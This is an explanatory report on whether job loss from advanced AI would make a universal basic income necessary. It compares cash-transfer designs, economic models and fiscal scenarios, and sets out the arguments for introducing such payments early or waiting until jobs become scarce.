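# Whether job loss from advanced AI would make a basic income necessary, and how to judge when

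## What a basic income is, and what it would mean for jobs to become scarce

A basic income, also called a universal basic income (UBI), is a regular cash payment to every member of a population, with no test of income and no requirement to work. People have defended it on many grounds, including the relief of poverty, but the argument that has drawn the most attention over the past decade is that if artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of what people now do for wages, people will have to get money some other way. Many who accept this argument still oppose a basic income today, because most adults who want a job can find one, but think it would become necessary later. Whether they are right depends partly on what a basic income does that other payments don't, and partly on what it would mean for jobs to become scarce.

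### Four ways of paying people

The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity, gives a standard definition in *About basic income*. A basic income is paid regularly, in cash rather than in food or vouchers, to every individual rather than to households, with no test of means or willingness to work. BIEN leaves open how large the payment is, who pays for it and which existing benefits it replaces, and these details matter a good deal. For example, Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, promised every adult American citizen $1,000 a month. According to Yang 2020's *The Freedom Dividend, Defined*, people on most welfare programmes would have had to choose between their current benefits and the cash. Someone receiving $900 a month in welfare would have gained $100 by switching, while someone receiving none would have gained the full $1,000.

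Governments have other ways to send people money. Targeted support goes only to people who meet a condition, such as low income or recent job loss. Many American city pilots that newspapers call basic income are targeted in this way, and the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* uses the term "guaranteed income" for them. A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman championed in the 1960s, pays the most to people with no income and less to people as they earn more. Unemployment insurance temporarily pays people who have lost a job, and it usually depends on their work record.

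Suppose one single adult has no earnings and has not had a job for years, a second earns $30,000 a year, and a third lost a $40,000-a-year job a month ago and has not found another. The basic income is Yang's $1,000 a month, and the targeted scheme pays the same amount to anyone whose current income is below $1,250 a month. The negative income tax pays $1,000 a month to someone with no earnings, and 30 cents less for each dollar earned. Unemployment insurance replaces half the former wage for six months. All of these figures except Yang's $1,000 are invented.

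| Monthly payment | No earnings, long out of work | Earning $30,000 a year | Laid off last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Targeted support | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Negative income tax | $1,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Unemployment insurance | $0 | $0 | $1,667, for six months |

The worker on $30,000 a year gets $250 a month because 30% of their $2,500 monthly earnings, or $750, is subtracted from the $1,000. The payment reaches zero at $40,000 a year. The laid-off worker gets the most from unemployment insurance, but only for half a year.

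Targeted support and a negative income tax would help the laid-off worker promptly only if they were based on current income, but tax offices tend to know what people earned last year, not last month. This worker earned $40,000 last year, which is far above the limit for targeted support and exactly the point where the negative income tax payment reaches zero. Both schemes would therefore pay the worker nothing until the records were updated. A basic income would avoid this delay because it is paid without checking income.

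In other respects, a basic income and a negative income tax are more alike than they look in the table, which leaves out taxes. Chang, Han and Kim show in *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari* that a negative income tax can exactly reproduce the results of a basic income when everyone pays a single rate of income tax. In the example, if everyone received $12,000 a year and all earnings were taxed at 30%, the worker on $30,000 would pay $9,000 in tax and end up $3,000 ahead, or $250 a month.

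More money passes through the treasury under a basic income than under a negative income tax. For this worker and the person with no earnings together, the government pays out $24,000 and takes back $9,000 under the basic income, while under the negative income tax it just pays out $15,000. Chang and colleagues show that the negative income tax always has the smaller budget. According to the Tax Foundation, the economist Gregory Mankiw compared a means-tested payment with an equivalent basic income and concluded that anyone who supports one should support the other, and that looking at only the taxes or only the payments is misleading.

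Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, compared several versions of a basic income with existing American programmes. They found that a basic income would send a much larger share of the money to households that have no children, elderly people or disabled people. This looks like a defect while those households can live on wages, but less like one if they lose those wages, because the present system does least for them.

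### Three ways to lose a job

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that readers would soon hear a great deal about "technological unemployment", meaning joblessness that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected that within a century living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and people would share the remaining work by working fifteen hours a week.

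In a Gresham College lecture, the economist Susskind (2026) distinguishes two kinds of technological unemployment. It is "frictional" when there are enough jobs but people cannot take them because they have the wrong skills, live in the wrong place or do not see themselves in that sort of work. It is "structural" when there are not enough jobs. In a later lecture, Susskind (2026) asks whether technological progress might turn frictional unemployment into structural unemployment.

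In this report, job scarcity means a lasting shortage of jobs that pay enough to live on, for people who want to work. The definition includes pay because there could be plenty of vacancies that pay too little to live on. For example, if a machine could do a job for $3 an hour, an employer might still hire a person at that wage.

Someone who loses a job may be facing a recession, a slow change of occupations or a lasting shortage of jobs, and these feel much the same at first. In a recession, people spend less and firms cut staff, but most of the jobs return when spending recovers. Skidelsky (2012) points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost* that Keynes distinguished this kind of unemployment from technological unemployment. Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936 gave governments the means to fight unemployment caused by recessions. Temporary payments suit a recession because most people need support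 only until jobs return.

When occupations change slowly, the old jobs don't come back, but there are others. Workers can be helped by training, assistance with moving, or wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. A permanent payment to the whole population would be poorly suited to this problem. In a lasting job shortage, training mostly changes who gets the available jobs, and unemployment insurance runs out while jobs are still scarce. People then need either a continuing income from another source or a policy that creates work or shares it out.

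Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, arranged its own proposals along similar lines in 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends training grants and wage insurance if unemployment is around 5%, expanded unemployment insurance if it is around 10%, and long-term income replacement, which might include a basic income, if it is unprecedented. But the severity of unemployment is a poor guide to its cause, and a temporary shock can push the rate very high. American unemployment reached almost 15% during the Covid pandemic, as Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* notes, and was back under 4% within two years.

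### What the usual figures measure

The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, and the participation rate is the share of adults in the labour force. The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits; most of the rest goes to owners of capital.

The unemployment rate can fall because people stop looking for work. Suppose a town has 100 adults, of whom 60 have jobs and four are looking for one. Unemployment is four out of 64, or about 6%, and participation is 64%. If three of the four stop looking, unemployment falls to one in 61, or under 2%, although the town has not gained any jobs. Only the drop in participation, to 61%, is a sign that people have stopped looking.

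The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of American academics, writers and activists, made this complaint in 1964. It called the official unemployment rate, steady at about 5.5%, misleading because it left out discouraged people who had stopped looking for work. The committee said over eight million people wanted jobs and had none, compared with four million in the official statistics. It added that nearly 4% of the labour force had wanted full-time work in 1962 but found only part-time jobs.

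A fall in participation doesn't always mean that jobs are scarce, since people also leave the labour force to study or retire. Both rates could also hold steady while pay fell and profits rose, leaving people employed but worse off. Anthropic gives this as a reason for governments to watch wages and the labour share as well.

### Three questions in one

The claim that AI would make a basic income necessary runs together three questions:

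1. Would people need income from outside work?
2. Would a basic income be the right way to supply it?
3. How would anyone know when to begin?

Someone can accept that people would need income from outside work and still reject a basic income. The state could instead pay only those without work, or give citizens shares in the companies that own the machines. The size of the payment also matters, because one that suits a country with plenty of jobs may be much too small for a country without them. Yang's campaign conceded that $12,000 a year is barely enough to live on in many places, and said that people would still need to work to get ahead. That amount may be sensible as an addition to wages, but it would replace less than a third of the laid-off worker's $40,000.

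Timing is a separate difficulty, because governments are slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, while AI changes beyond recognition. Waiting for proof of a lasting job shortage may leave people without an income while the government legislates, but a government that acts on the first bad job figures may create a permanent programme in response to a recession.

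### How automation became an argument for basic income

Keynes wanted to share out the work and never concluded that the state should pay everyone, but the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution did. In March 1964 its members, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken". They asked for an adequate income for every individual and family as a right, and for public works, cheap housing and 100,000 additional teachers a year to ease the transition. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, thought the transitional programme better suited to the old economy of scarcity. Theobald wanted a "basic living guarantee" and predicted, according to The Nation's *This Week in 'Nation' History*, that no conceivable rate of growth would keep unemployment from rising. Unemployment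 fell below 4% in 1966 and stayed there for the rest of the decade. A guaranteed income still came close to becoming law as a measure against poverty. In April 1970 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give families a minimum income, but it stalled in the Senate.

Interest in basic income revived around 2016, mainly because of fear of automation, according to the Stanford Basic Income Lab. Yang built a campaign on that fear, predicting in *The Freedom Dividend* (2020) that a third of American workers would lose their jobs to automation by 2030. The heads of AI companies have since taken up the idea, but their views differ and some have shifted. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2025 that he was still "kind of excited" about universal basic income but preferred an ownership share in what AI creates (Rajan, 2026, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*). By the spring of 2026 he no longer thought fixed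 cash payments were enough on their own (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). In April 2026 Elon Musk called for a "Universal HIGH INCOME" paid in federal cheques as the best answer to AI unemployment (The Washington Times, 2026), but in September, after a White House meeting, he said that jobs would evolve rather than disappear (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). Amodei thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. All three run companies that stand to profit from the change, and Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, warns that a guaranteed payment could become a way to buy public acceptance while ownership stays in a few hands.

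### Three positions

Those who would wait think a basic income is unnecessary while most adults can find paid work, and becomes necessary only when jobs are scarce. In a similar spirit, Andrew McAfee of MIT called thinking about a post-work world "incredibly premature", as *Automation, Robots, and Job Losses Could Make Universal Income a Reality* (Darrow, 2017) reported. Those who would start earlier agree with Mureithi that the case for a basic income rests on security, freedom and a fair share of common wealth, and so does not depend on mass unemployment. Those who prefer other measures think wage subsidies, targeted benefits, public jobs or shares in capital would do more good for the money, even if jobs were scarce. They can draw on *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (Kearney and Mogstad, 2019), which argued for wage subsidies and targeted cash in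 an economy that still had plenty of work.

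## The view that a basic income is needed only once jobs are scarce

People who would wait until jobs are scarce object that most of the money from a basic income would now go to people who can support themselves, and that some of those people might give up useful work. Both objections weaken as jobs disappear, because more people need the money and fewer have useful work to give up. Someone can therefore oppose a basic income in 2026 and favour one in 2046, if jobs are scarce by then, without changing their principles.

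### The cost of paying everyone

In a hypothetical group of 20 adults, one has no income and the other 19 each earn $40,000 a year. Giving $12,000 only to the person without an income would cost a government $12,000, while giving it to all 20 would cost $240,000, or 20 times as much. If 12 of the 20 had no income, paying only those 12 would cost $144,000. Paying everyone would still cost $240,000, but that is only about 1.7 times as much.

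These figures leave out taxes, which narrow the gap. With 19 people earning, a flat tax of 1.6% on earnings would pay for the targeted support, and a flat tax of 31.6% would pay for the basic income. Each earner would pay $12,632 in tax under the basic income but get $12,000 back, for a net cost of $632, the same as under targeted support. But the basic income would reward extra work less, because an earner would keep $684 of an additional $1,000, compared with $984 under targeted support.

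Targeted support also discourages work, because a person without an income may lose the whole $12,000 by taking a job. Targeting gives a few people a strong reason not to work, while a basic income gives nearly everyone a weaker one. This favours targeting when few people need help, but much less when 12 in 20 would lose their payment by finding a job.

Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that giving every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3 trillion annually, or 75% of federal spending in 2017. Kearney and Mogstad estimate that a smaller payment of $10,000 a year would cost about $2.5 trillion, and object that it would leave far less for the people in most need.

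A government might try to fund a basic income by cancelling existing benefits. To see who would lose, Hoynes and Rothstein used a 2017 survey of American households. They added up public pensions, disability payments, cash welfare, food assistance and tax credits, and adjusted for household size.

| Type of household | Average benefits per person, per year |
|---|---|
| Someone aged 62 or over, no children | $12,600 |
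| Someone disabled, no children or older people | $8,000 |
| Children | $2,200 |
| None of these | $500 |

Sharing the same money equally would therefore cost old and disabled people the most, and would move a great deal of money from low earners to higher earners. If the government kept Social Security (the public pension) and the health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, cancelling the other main benefits would pay for only about a fifth of the basic income.

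Hoynes and Rothstein acknowledge that a generous basic income would help the poor a lot if progressive taxes paid for it. Their figures are a strong argument against replacing today's benefits with a basic income, but the objection to adding one to those benefits is simply the cost.

### When it makes sense to stop working

The other complaint is that people may work less if they get money without working. Experiments can measure how much less, but Hoynes and Rothstein point out that this effect is no longer a primary concern if a basic income is a response to disappearing jobs. It might even be good if people used the money to leave badly paid work.

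The economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, made this idea precise. Their model starts with one person, who has a fixed amount of time and divides it between work and leisure. It uses these symbols:

- c is what the person consumes in a year, and c₀ is the least they need to survive.
- ℓ is the fraction of their time they spend working, so 1 − ℓ is the fraction left for leisure.
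- w is what they would produce if they worked all the time available.
- T is their income from anything other than work, such as benefits or dividends.

The person's consumption is what they produce plus their other income, so c = wℓ + T. Their wellbeing is u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ), where u is the value they get from consumption above survival level and v is the value of their leisure. Both rise at a diminishing rate, so an extra dollar adds less when the person already has plenty of money, and an extra hour off adds less when they already have plenty of free time.

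There are three possible outcomes, which Korinek and Juelfs call regions:

1. **Perish.** If T + w is less than c₀, the person cannot survive even by working all the time.
2. **Work.** If T is less than c₀ but the person can earn the rest, they have to work. If T is more than c₀, they could live without working, but it is still worth working if w is above a threshold.
3. **Do not work.** If T is more than c₀ and w is at or below the threshold, the person is better off with the free time.

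When T is more than c₀, the threshold is

w̄(T) = v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

The prime marks mean "the value of a little more". v′(1) is the value of the first bit of leisure that someone with all their time free would give up, and u′(T − c₀) is the value of an extra dollar to someone living on T alone. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of dollars that would just make up for the first bit of work. As T rises, an extra dollar is worth less, so the threshold rises.

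Korinek and Juelfs leave u and v general. Suppose, for example, that both are natural logarithms. The slope of ln(x) is 1/x, so v′(1) is 1, u′(T − c₀) is 1/(T − c₀), and the threshold is T − c₀. The person should therefore work only if their full-time output would be more than the income they already have above survival level. When they do work, the best fraction of their time to spend on it is ½ × [1 − (T − c₀)/w].

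Here are four invented cases, all with a survival level of $10,000 a year.

| Output if working all the time (w) | Other income (T) | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $4,000 | None | Perishes |
| $60,000 | $4,000 | None | Works 55% of the time, out of need |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | Works 25% of the time, by choice |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | Does not work |

The last two people have the same income from other sources, but only the less productive one stops working. The size of the payment also matters. With a payment of $12,000 and no other income, the threshold would be only $2,000, so hardly anyone would stop working altogether.

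Korinek and Juelfs then extend the model to many people. They imagine a planner who decides how much each person works and consumes, aiming for the highest total wellbeing and counting everyone equally. The planner gives everyone the same consumption, because a dollar does the most good for whoever has the least. The planner also lets the least productive people stop working first, because they value an hour off as much as anyone else but produce less in an hour of work.

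In the logarithmic example, if consumption is $50,000 per person, everyone whose full-time work would add less than $40,000 to output should stop working. If machines raise consumption to $110,000 per person, the cut-off rises to $100,000. Machines can also reduce what a person's work adds, which pushes more people below the cut-off. Eventually the machines produce enough on their own that nobody should work.

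Unlike any government, this planner knows how productive everyone is and can ask the most productive people to work the longest hours for the same income as everyone else. A real government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, and people tend not to do extra work for no extra income. Korinek and Juelfs call the planner's world "Panglossian" and use it only as a benchmark. Even without such a planner, society loses little when someone whose work adds little stops working. Those who keep working may even gain, since Korinek and Juelfs show that wages rise when extra income leads people to work less.

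The basic model also treats work purely as a burden on the worker. Korinek and Juelfs add the identity, company and structure that people get from a job. Someone who values these enough should keep working even if their output is worth nothing. For someone who doesn't, a payment smaller than the lost wage would be full compensation, because they also gain free time. In the logarithmic example, a person with $10,000 of other income who earns $30,000 by working half the time would be just as well off with an extra $15,000 and no job. I would not read much into the exact amount, since it depends on the invented preferences.

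### Targeted benefits now, a basic income later

Korinek and Juelfs think existing benefits in most advanced countries do more for people in need than a basic income of the same cost would. They expect this to change if wages fall below what it costs to stay alive. The great majority of people would then need support, so there would be little point in checking who needed it. Checking would also be harder, because income from capital is much more difficult to measure than wages. And a payment to everyone would spare people the stigma of an income test.

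Even when 12 people in 20 have no income, 40% of the money for a basic income goes to the other eight. However many people lose their income, a basic income is therefore never cheaper than perfect targeting. It is the better choice only if targeting goes wrong often enough.

Targeted aid can miss many of the people who qualify for it. According to Hoynes and Rothstein, only about half the families eligible for America's main cash welfare programme before 1996 took part, partly because of stigma. The United States has roughly 250 million adults, so a programme that missed half of those in need would leave out about 6 million people if 5% of adults needed help, and 75 million if 60% did.

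Korinek and Juelfs, however, would delay only the large payment and would set up the system for paying it now. They would stop making existing benefits depend on work and introduce a modest basic income that grows with the part of national income that does not come from labour.

Amodei's support for long-term payments is more clearly conditional. In the 2026 statement that Knight quotes, the condition is that job displacement is large and "permanently drives down the demand for labor". He thinks "a significant fraction of the labor force" would then probably need support, perhaps through a universal basic income, with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains to pay for it. Fortune (2026) reports that before then, he would collect better data on displacement and use incentives to slow or reduce it.

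The statement applies only if the fall in the demand for labour is permanent, which rules out even a deep recession. It also refers to support for "a significant fraction" of workers, not for everyone.

### Four scenarios for the United States

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe four scenarios for the next 30 years and what the federal government might do in each. They started from the Congressional Budget Office's projections, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. They then added extra growth in productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. They did not estimate how likely each scenario was.

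| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Effect on work | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% higher | Lower by 39% of GDP |
| 2. Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 16% higher | Lower by 49% of GDP |
| 3. Old jobs go, new jobs come | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 point | The richest fifth | 16% higher | Lower by 49% of GDP |
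| 4. Permanent displacement | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 points | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 35% higher | Lower by 49% of GDP |

The figures for GDP and debt show the difference from what they would have been without the extra growth, before any change in policy. Productivity gains are twice as large under permanent displacement as under unequal growth, but debt falls no further because the United States taxes capital more lightly than labour. If the extra income were instead taxed at the average rate for the richest fifth, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

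Dynan and colleagues list more possible responses with each scenario. With shared growth, the government might just let spending keep up with the economy. With unequal growth, it might also expand means-tested benefits or public services. When new jobs replace old ones, they add unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training. They add a basic income only under permanent displacement, alongside public jobs, earlier retirement, higher taxes on capital and public ownership of shares. They do not say which responses they would choose.

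The numbers do not fit the targeting argument very well, although this looks like support for waiting. Permanent displacement reduces the number of workers by 6%, about 10 million people in a labour force of roughly 170 million. Giving each of them $15,000 a year would cost around $150 billion. Dynan and colleagues put the cost of giving $15,000 to everyone at more than $5 trillion. Even in their most extreme scenario, most adults have jobs, and targeted support would cost less than a thirtieth as much as universal payments before taxes.

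A better reason for a basic income in that scenario is the distribution of income, not the scarcity of jobs. The economy is 35% larger, but people who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI, because all the gains go to owners of capital. A basic income would give those workers a share of the gains, which support for the jobless alone would not do.

### What to do in the meantime

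A government can help unemployed workers while it waits to introduce a basic income. In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, the economist Martha Gimbel wants to repair unemployment insurance, which already exists in all 50 states and pays people who lose their jobs in any industry. A basic income would need a huge budget and a new system for deciding who qualifies and delivering the money.

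Gimbel's main reason is that nobody knows whose jobs AI will take. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them. Radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. If the government had set up a subsidy for radiologists, it would have gone to people who didn't need it. Unemployment insurance avoids this mistake because nobody has to predict which jobs will disappear, or prove that AI was responsible when they do.

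The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also recommends strengthening the safety net now for people who lose a job for any reason. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that labour unions run a better system of jobless benefits and retraining, which would also help them recruit members. Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes insurance to protect workers from disruption by AI and presents it as affordable for the country.

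Insurance of this general kind might be affordable. Dynan and colleagues estimate that about 3 million people at a time would be affected in the scenario where old jobs disappear but new ones are created. If each had earned $40,000 and received half of that for a full year, the insurance would cost $60 billion a year. That is my own rough figure, not the cost of any of these plans, but it is about 2% of the $3 trillion needed for a basic income of $12,000 per adult.

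American unemployment insurance generally pays about half a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Many people whose occupation has collapsed would need longer to find a new one. The usual objection to longer benefits is that people put off looking for work, and Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that the unemployed search harder as their benefits run out. But they also cite research showing that the best level of benefits is higher when jobs are scarce. The logic, much the same as in Korinek and Juelfs's model, is that encouraging people to search harder achieves less when there are fewer jobs to find.

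### Who would be left out

Unemployment insurance works badly for people with little work history. A graduate who cannot find a first job has no former wage to replace. Gig workers and people in informal work often do not qualify either, and Dynan and colleagues note that unemployment is hard to define for them. Gimbel admits in The Argument that the system has gaps and that it faltered under the strain of Covid.

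Other benefits do not fill these gaps. Hoynes and Rothstein found that households with no earnings, and with no children, older people or disabled people in them, received an average of only about $2,000 per person a year in benefits, with a median below $250. For these adults, the alternative to a basic income today is close to no support at all, rather than the well-targeted support that advocates of waiting often imply is available.

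A reader's comment beneath The Argument takes this further. If AI eliminated all the jobs, the reader argues, the government would have to remove the six-month limit on unemployment benefits, and then the requirement to keep applying for work. People would then get a permanent income or nothing, depending on how their last job ended. To be fair to people who had never had a job, such as students, the government would also have to stop requiring a work history, and the benefit would become a basic income.

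I think this is right about a world with no jobs at all, but it is a weaker argument about the years before that. A government could drop the work-history requirement and keep an income test, which would help the graduate without paying the surgeon. That would be targeted support rather than a basic income. The gaps in unemployment insurance are a good reason to build broader support now, and people who want to hold off on a basic income can say so without contradicting themselves, and probably should more often. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job losses would need responses other than unemployment insurance in any case.

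### When is "once jobs are scarce"?

The larger problem with waiting until jobs are scarce is that nobody has said exactly how scarce they must be. Before taxes, a basic income costs 20 times as much as perfectly targeted support when 5% of adults lack an income, 10 times as much when 10% do, four times when 25% do and twice when half do. The ratio falls gradually, and there is no point at which a basic income suddenly becomes the right policy. Korinek and Juelfs's model has no such point either, because people stop working one after another, starting with the least productive.

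People can also disagree about whether jobs are already scarce enough to justify a basic income. In 2019, Hoynes and Rothstein wrote that for less-skilled workers the "robot apocalypse scenario is already here". They pointed to decades of stagnant wages and to falling labor force participation among people aged 25 to 54, which dropped between 2000 and 2016 by more than five percentage points for men and three for women. Most adults of that age had jobs throughout, so someone who wants to wait could reasonably say that jobs were not scarce in 2016, though people who had given up looking for work might disagree.

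Amodei's condition is stricter but even harder to check, because one would have to know that a fall in the demand for labour will never reverse.

Dynan and colleagues say that by waiting, the government could aim its policies at the problems that actually appear, but they warn that slow data would add to the delays in Congress. When Chinese imports destroyed American manufacturing jobs in the 2000s, much of the debate about how to respond came only after the damage was entrenched. With AI, delay might also make some policies impossible, because the owners of capital would have grown richer and more powerful by then. Congress could reduce the delay by passing laws in advance that take effect automatically when unemployment or the capital share of income crosses a set level.

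## The view that payments should begin before jobs are scarce

Some people who want a basic income now would want one even if AI took no jobs, because they want to increase freedom, reduce poverty or give everyone a fair share of inherited wealth. Others think scarce jobs are the main reason to pay everyone, but expect a government that waits for the shortage to respond too late. New employment figures might change the second group's minds, but should matter much less to the first.

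### Reasons that do not depend on jobs

The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs and the political scientist Yannick Vanderborght made probably the best-known modern case in their book *Basic Income* (2017). It rests on what Van Parijs calls "real freedom", which is having both the legal right and the means to do what one might want to do. A cleaner with no savings, for example, has the right to quit but can't afford to. People receive a basic income whether or not they work, so they can refuse a job they hate or accept a badly paid one they like without losing benefits.

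In Korinek and Juelfs's model, as people's income from sources other than work rises, they care more about what a job is like and less about the pay, so employers have to offer better conditions.

Many people think it is unfair for someone who could work but prefers to surf to live off people who do. Van Parijs and Vanderborght answer that nobody earns all of their income by their own efforts. An electrician in California today earns many times what an equally hardworking one earned in 1900, largely because other people invented better tools and built a richer economy. If a basic income is a share of that inheritance, the surfer has as good a claim to it as the electrician.

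Thomas Paine made a similar argument in 1797, proposing a lump sum for everyone who reached adulthood to make up for the unequal distribution of land. Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan's Ford School, applies the idea to AI, which companies have built from other people's data and from centuries of public and private investment. Stevenson would tax the use of data and the profits of the most successful digital and AI firms, and pay out the money as a regular dividend, much as Alaska gives its residents a share of its oil revenue.

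The inheritance argument may justify paying more people than most of its supporters want. Inherited knowledge such as algebra and the steam engine came from several countries, so it is hard to see why the heirs should all live in one. Korinek and Juelfs accept that a truly universal payment would go to everyone in the world. They calculated in 2022 that even $100 a year each would cost $790 billion, about as much as the combined earnings of the ten most profitable companies. They also noted that no institution exists that could collect or distribute the money.

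Poverty is a more familiar reason to start payments early. *A Working State Needs a Basic Income* (Lee, 2026), which BIEN published in November 2026, discusses a British plan to reform benefits for young people. Lee objects that means-tested benefits start when something goes wrong in a person's life and shrink as things improve, which penalises progress. A basic income would not shrink, although the taxes to pay for it would take a little more from nearly everyone who works.

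In June 2026 BIEN published an article arguing that the best case for basic income does not depend on paid work disappearing, though AI makes the policy more urgent. The article criticises Andrew Yang's campaign for resting its case on automation. It argues that people already need money of their own to study, leave an abusive partner, look after a child or recover from an illness, and would still need it if the AI boom ended.

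This view doesn't make a basic income any cheaper, but it changes what counts as waste. In the earlier example of 20 adults, 19 of whom had jobs, $228,000 of the $240,000 went to people who could support themselves. Advocates of waiting call that bad targeting. People who believe in a common inheritance consider it no more badly targeted than a dividend paid to a rich shareholder. This disagreement is about what people are owed, so more evidence about jobs will not settle it.

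### Statistics and laws are slow

People who want to prepare for job scarcity worry first about delay. Official figures might miss the early damage, because much of it could happen to people who never lose a job. BIEN gives as examples a designer who loses contracts without becoming unemployed and a junior lawyer whom no firm hires. By the time the unemployment rate rises, a government may need years to catch up.

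Supporters of starting early usually cite the "China shock" as a precedent. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010. Imports caused only part of the fall. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson did not publish their influential study of the places that suffered most until 2013, when many of the factories had been closed for a decade.

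But the United States already had Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs to imports. Congress created it in 1962, almost 40 years before the shock. In Fradkin and Benzell's podcast episode *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*, the labour economist Ioana Marinescu explains that Congress strictly capped the programme's funding, so it helped very few of the workers whom trade had exposed to competition. A programme that starts early therefore also needs a budget that grows with the number of people who need help, without a new vote each time.

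Anton Korinek, who co-developed the model in the previous section, thinks AI will leave even less time. Korinek said in 2026 that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, but that AI may give them only a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

### Payment systems take time to build

Even a government that acts quickly needs a way to get money to people. Over 20 million Americans lost their jobs because of the pandemic within weeks in the spring of 2020. According to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, old computer systems delayed unemployment benefits and restricted what Congress could do. Some people waited months, according to The Argument. Many states' computers could not calculate a supplement to match each person's lost wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week instead, and many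 low-paid workers got more from benefits than they had from their jobs.

Congress also set up temporary programmes for the contractors, gig workers and part-time employees whom unemployment insurance left out. The programmes helped many people but attracted a lot of fraud. Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, points out that the ordinary system still excludes millions of such workers.

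Direct payments, another part of the pandemic response, went much better. In late March 2020 Congress approved $1,200 for most adults, and by early June the tax agency had sent out about 159 million payments. It had the most trouble with people who earned too little to file a tax return. The payment that most resembled a basic income was the quickest to arrive, which counts against the claim that a basic income would take years to set up. Checking people's work records and former wages slowed the other aid, and a basic income does not require those checks.

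The pandemic is therefore better evidence for repairing unemployment insurance and keeping an up-to-date register of everyone's bank details than for starting to pay everyone years in advance. A small regular payment would help keep the register accurate, since people would have a reason to report a change of account, but it would be expensive if that were its only purpose.

### People without jobs may have less power

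Workers can threaten to strike only while somebody needs their work. If AI makes them easy to replace, they may have trouble winning support just when they need it most, especially if the owners of AI companies have become very rich. Marinescu worries that the winners will then ask, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*).

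Nobody knows yet who will gain from advanced AI. A software engineer who may be either rich or unemployed in ten years has a selfish reason to vote for a safety net today, but will lose that reason once the outcome is clear. Marinescu compares this uncertainty to a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people choose fairer rules when they do not know what position they will have in society.

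In March 2026 BIEN reported on an "AI Dividend", in which two nonprofits give $1,000 a month for a year to workers who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. The organisers planned to help 25 to 50 people and had about $300,000, which is enough for 25. They hoped to expand by persuading profitable AI companies to donate. BIEN would rather give the public a permanent claim on the wealth from AI than rely on charity from the firms that cause the disruption.

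A good argument for waiting is that emergencies make governments generous. In March 2020, Congress passed a $2 trillion relief package that it would not have passed in January. If AI caused mass unemployment while the economy boomed, the problem would be obvious, there would be plenty of money to spend on it, and the unemployed could still vote.

The value of passing a basic income law early probably depends on how many people lose their jobs, and how suddenly. The pandemic threatened nearly everyone at once, but AI might displace translators one year and accountants the next, so that the people losing work were always a minority. In Dynan and colleagues' permanent displacement scenario, 10 million Americans would be out of work, and other voters could easily outvote them. A law passed beforehand would help people in that position most. If most adults had lost their jobs, they would need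 it less, at least in a working democracy, because they could vote for payments themselves.

### A small payment that grows

The modest basic income that Korinek and Juelfs would introduce now is a compromise between starting early and waiting, because it would rise automatically with the part of national income that does not go to workers. Put as a formula:

payment now = starting payment × (non-labour income now ÷ non-labour income at the start)

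If the labour share falls, the non-labour share rises, and so does the payment. The payment also rises if the economy grows and the labour share stays the same. The table shows how a payment of $1,000 a year would change if the labour share started at 60% and the population stayed the same. The starting payment and all the cases are invented.

| What happens to the economy | Labour share | Non-labour income (total income at the start = 100) | Yearly payment |
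|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40 | $1,000 |
| Same size, but workers get less of it | 50% | 50 | $1,250 |
| 35% larger, shared as before | 60% | 54 | $1,350 |
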